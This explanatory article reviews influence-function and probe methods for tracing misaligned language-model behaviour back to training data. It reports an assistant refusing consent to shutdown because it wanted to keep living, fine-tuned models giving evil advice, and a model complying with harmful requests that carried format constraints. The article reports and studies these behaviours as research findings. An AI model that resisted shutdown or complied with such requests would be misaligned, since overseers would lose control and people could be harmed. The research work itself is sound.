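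Correlations alone can't show which ranking is right for a given model, so Paulo and colleagues also retrained OLMo after filtering its data with other models' scores. Filtering with these scores usually changed misalignment in the expected direction, but less than filtering with OLMo's own scores did. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, and scores could transfer well from one model to another but poorly back.

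A real difference in what the models learn could explain this. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* argues that the spread of misalignment depends partly on how difficult the task is for the model. An example that teaches one model something new may have little effect on another that already readily gives similar advice. The measurement could also contribute. If each model's query came from its own answers, as in the main experiment, the scores explain somewhat different behavior in each model. Paulo and colleagues say the lack of a clear family pattern could be an artifact of how they computed influence.

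This limits how much compute a developer can save by using a small model to screen data for a large one. The small model's ranking may find some of the right examples, but it will miss others that matter only to the large model. The comparisons between models all used gradient similarity, so they don't show whether a curvature correction would make rankings transfer better. EK-FAC estimates curvature from the model as well as the data, so it could instead make the rankings more specific to each model.

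## How the query and the intervention affect the blame

The curvature approximation is one of several choices that affect which training examples are blamed for a behavior. The investigator also decides how to turn the behavior into a query, which layers to include, and whether to test the ranking by deleting, relabeling or rewriting examples. Experiments with language models suggest these choices can matter as much as the curvature matrix, and sometimes more.

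### Reading a list without retraining

Retraining a very large model is rarely practical, so investigators often judge an influence ranking by reading its top entries. Grosse and colleagues studied a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue. The team used EK-FAC to find the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of this answer in models of different sizes.

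In the model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages share short strings of words with the answer but little or no meaning. One is about Anglican churches in colonial America that were used to "existing" under their own authority, and another is about an Israeli coalition government with no right to "continue existing". In the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage is a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The next is about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both passages share the answer's theme of wanting to go on living, but few of its words.

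Such lists do support some conclusions. When Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages as queries, the top results always contained the passage itself. If the model had copied its shutdown answer from a single text, and the search had covered that text, the text would probably have appeared in the results too. The scores also show that the Hal scene can't have produced the answer alone. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

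Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training data. They consider the lists only weak evidence against sophisticated planning, because the influence behind a planning ability could be spread over so many passages that none ranks near the top. The lists also come from pretrained models, whereas the answer came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They may therefore help explain how a pretrained model could come to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

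The search also covered only a small part of the corpus, at least ten million passages, and the displayed results leave out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. Those passages often looked irrelevant, but Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether they were errors or real influences, so leaving them out may make the rankings look more sensible than they are.

Readers also can't tell how much the contrast between the two models depends on EK-FAC. For the smaller model, Grosse and colleagues repeated the search on 100,000 passages using the plain gradient dot product. EK-FAC's top result was a talk about the 300 Spartans containing the phrase "as long as possible", which is also in the answer. The dot product's top result was a craft tutorial with no visible connection. For a query about measuring inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained relevant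 keywords, compared with 10 of the dot product's. Passages with large gradients may explain part of this difference, and cosine similarity would have ranked them lower.

They did not report the same comparison for the 52-billion-parameter model, so its thematic matches might differ under another curvature matrix. The choice of layers also affected that model's results. For the inflation query, the top passage was about the consumer price index, which is the answer to the query, when only the upper or lower third of the layers was used, but it was a general survey of economic indicators when only the middle third was used.

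### Using an internal direction as the query

A model's answer contains much besides the trait under investigation. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, but it also mentions identity verification, privacy and free speech law. When the query was the loss on this answer, the most influential groups of training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

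Their alternative, Concept Influence, measures the trait inside the model. Let a(x) be the activations of one layer on a test text x, and let v be a direction in those activations that stands for the trait. One way to find v is to train a probe to separate activations on texts with and without the trait. The query is then

q = −vᵀa(x)

The minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues omit, ensures that a positive score still means the example contributed to the trait. If B_x contains the first derivatives of a(x) with respect to the parameters, and C is the curvature matrix, the influence score is

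score(z) = −vᵀ B_x C⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This query traced the revenge answer to groups of examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. However, the score leaves out an example's effect on layers after the chosen one, because those layers cannot affect a(x) and EK-FAC treats layers separately.

#### From Concept Influence to a cheap probe score

Concept Influence takes as much computation as an ordinary influence score. A series of replacements turns it into something much cheaper:

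1. Replace C with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does.
2. Use the chain rule to write ∇L(z) as B_zᵀd, where d is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's activations. This holds for the parameters that affect those activations, and B_x is zero for the others. The score becomes −vᵀ B_x B_zᵀ d.
3. Replace B_x B_zᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀd.
4. The vector −d points in the direction that lowers the training loss. Replace it with the activations on the training response minus those on the model's own response to the same prompt. This gives a score called projection difference.
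5. Drop the model's own response, which saves the work of generating it. The remaining score, called vector filter, is the dot product of v with the activations on the training example.

Kowal and colleagues call the two scores that take less compute first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation shows how the scores are related, but it does not bound the error from any replacement. Step 3 is especially drastic because it replaces B_x B_zᵀ with the identity matrix. B_x B_zᵀ describes how a parameter change that suits the training example also changes the activations on the test text, and using the identity matrix assumes that this effect carries over completely. That is doubtful if the training example is a wrong solution to a math problem and the test question is about revenge.

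#### Results on emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. They removed examples from the top or bottom of each ranking, retrained, and used a judge model to rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

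Concept Influence outperformed standard EK-FAC influence on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute also beat standard influence on the opinions and medical advice datasets, which are close to the test questions, but vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math dataset. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend probes when the training data resemble the test questions, and gradients when the two differ greatly.

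Standard influence and Concept Influence both used EK-FAC and the same kind of test answers, so the improvement comes from the query. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. By comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC had rank correlations of at least 0.97 in the grammar experiments when the rest of the scheme stayed the same. The models and data differ between these comparisons, but changing the query seems to reorder examples far more than correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues does. Running Concept Influence with the identity matrix in place of the curvature matrix would show how much curvature adds to the better query, but the paper doesn't report this test.

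Vector filter, the fastest score to compute, did best on ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a large set of conversations written by people raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. Vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC.

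#### Skipping layers

Kowal and colleagues also tested whether they could save computation by using only some of the layers. Even with only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores usually correlated above 0.9 with the scores from all layers. For the medical and math datasets, however, the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. The test measures agreement with the full calculation, not accuracy. For their main results, they used all the attention layers and no MLP layers, the opposite of what Grosse and colleagues did.

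### A harmful side effect of preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B during preference training, which teaches a model to favor the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one. Most attribution tests instead use harmful data that researchers added on purpose.

After this training, the model complied with many harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. For instance, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 percent of the time when the request also said "no more than 50 words". Before preference training, it refused both versions.

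Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a probe from 150 such requests by averaging the difference in activations between the new model's harmful answer and the old model's refusal. It then compared the probe with the difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. These pairs plausibly taught the model to comply, and retraining supported this explanation.

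| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping the responses removes the original training signal and also trains the model in the opposite direction, so its larger effect doesn't mean that the original pairs caused 78 percent of the behavior. The result for source models also needs care, because removing four of the twenty language models that wrote the responses would delete about 37 percent of the pairs if all contributed equally, compared with 8 percent in the first row. Each ranking method identified a different set of four models, so the choice of method changed which sources were blamed.

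Goodfire also tested LESS, a gradient-based method that compares compressed gradients after rescaling them with the optimizer's statistics. LESS doesn't invert a full curvature matrix, so this comparison is not a test of EK-FAC. LESS and a language model judge both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed. Once built, the probe needed about 12 GPU-hours to rank the whole dataset, compared with 128 for LESS.

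### When filtering fails

Filtering worked much worse on the broad assistant behaviors that Rosser and Lee studied. Even removing the highest-ranked 25 percent of documents was generally no better than removing random ones, except for refusal. EK-FAC, probes, activation methods and a language model judge all had this problem, so a better curvature matrix alone is unlikely to solve it.

Editing the data didn't help either. Bold text is easy to identify, so Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training documents, but the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. This fits their suspicion that the model already had most of these behaviors before fine-tuning. An earlier stage of training had included data similar to the fine-tuning set, and filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model that had skipped that stage.

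Refusal, by contrast, did not increase when Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, but it returned when they added the quarter of documents that the judge or probe ranked highest for it. This shows that those documents can teach refusal. Removing them would not have shown this if other documents taught it too. The behavior in OLMo 2 also involved refusal, so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest.

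### Rewriting the selected examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested different interventions on the same EK-FAC ranking. The behavior was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The query was the average log-probability of 300 abstaining answers. They selected, from 64,000 fine-tuning examples, the 1,600 that EK-FAC ranked most favorable to abstention and the 1,600 it ranked least favorable.

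Deleting either set or doubling its weight had unstable effects, some in the wrong direction, that did not reliably exceed those of random examples. Larger weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Luo and colleagues then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with short statements declining to answer. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

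| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most favorable rewritten | Least favorable rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking increased abstention more than rewriting random ones. Replacing the responses with statements of compliance reduced abstention, again with a larger effect for the selected examples. The gains in abstention were largest for the kinds of unanswerable question in the query, so the models were not simply refusing everything more often. But they did abstain wrongly more often. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77 percent to 68 percent after the least favorable examples were replaced.

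#### Why rewriting is not a test of blame

Rewriting a training example replaces the old version's influence with the new version's, so to first order its benefit is proportional to the new version's influence score minus the old one's. Suppose that an abstaining response to a relevant prompt has a score of 5, and the original responses have scores of 1 at the top of the ranking and −1 at the bottom. Rewriting then gives a benefit of 4 at the top and 6 at the bottom, while deletion changes the total by only 1 in either case. Most of the effect of rewriting comes from the new response, which was not in the original training data.

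This would explain why both ends of the ranking were useful, and why the bottom worked better in three of the four models. It also means the experiment shows only that EK-FAC found prompts where a new response has a large effect on abstention, not that the original responses caused the model's behavior. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish the predicted effect of reweighting an example from the example's wider potential for intervention.

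Curvature did seem to help find such prompts. In OLMo 2 1B, rewriting the examples that EK-FAC selected had the largest lasting effect, while most other methods, including TRAK and gradient similarity, had effects much closer to that of random selection. Ranking by the absolute value of the EK-FAC score also worked well, which suggests that the size of the score, which reflects how relevant an example is to abstention, mattered more than its sign. But the comparison covers only one model, and the methods might rank differently in a deletion test.

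Deletion is a more direct test of blame, but a null result could mean that the ranking is wrong, that the remaining examples teach the same behavior, that an earlier stage of training produced it, or that the effect is too small to detect. Luo and colleagues deleted only 2.5 percent of a broad dataset, whereas Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a narrow one and averaged over 12 models. Training on the selected examples alone, or adding them to unrelated data, can help distinguish a bad ranking from a redundant dataset.

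### What an investigation should report

Readers can't judge an influence ranking without knowing how the investigator produced and tested it. A useful report would include:

- The query as a formula, with the texts behind it. It should be clear whether the query uses one answer, an average, a contrast or an internal direction.
- The curvature matrix, the data used to estimate it, and the source of the labels. Any compression or further division into blocks belongs here too.
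- The damping constant and whether it applies to the summed or the average loss. Repeating the ranking with ten times more and ten times less damping would show whether the top examples depend on this choice.
- Any normalization, and any filter that removed results before anyone read them.
- The layers included, and whether training also changed layers that the analysis left out.
- The overlap between the top of the list and the top of a second method's list on the same model. The overlap between two training seeds under one method provides a useful comparison.
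- A retraining check that states what changed in the data, how many examples it affected and how many runs it included. Random sets of the same size should get the same treatment.

The retraining check is most informative about curvature when it removes only the examples that two methods disagree on. Suppose that EK-FAC and gradient similarity each select 1,180 of the 5,900 career-advice examples, with 800 in common. Removing either full list would mostly measure the effect of those 800. Removing only the 380 examples unique to each list, in separate sets of runs, would show which method's unique examples contribute more to the harmful answers. The effects would be smaller, so the test would need more runs.
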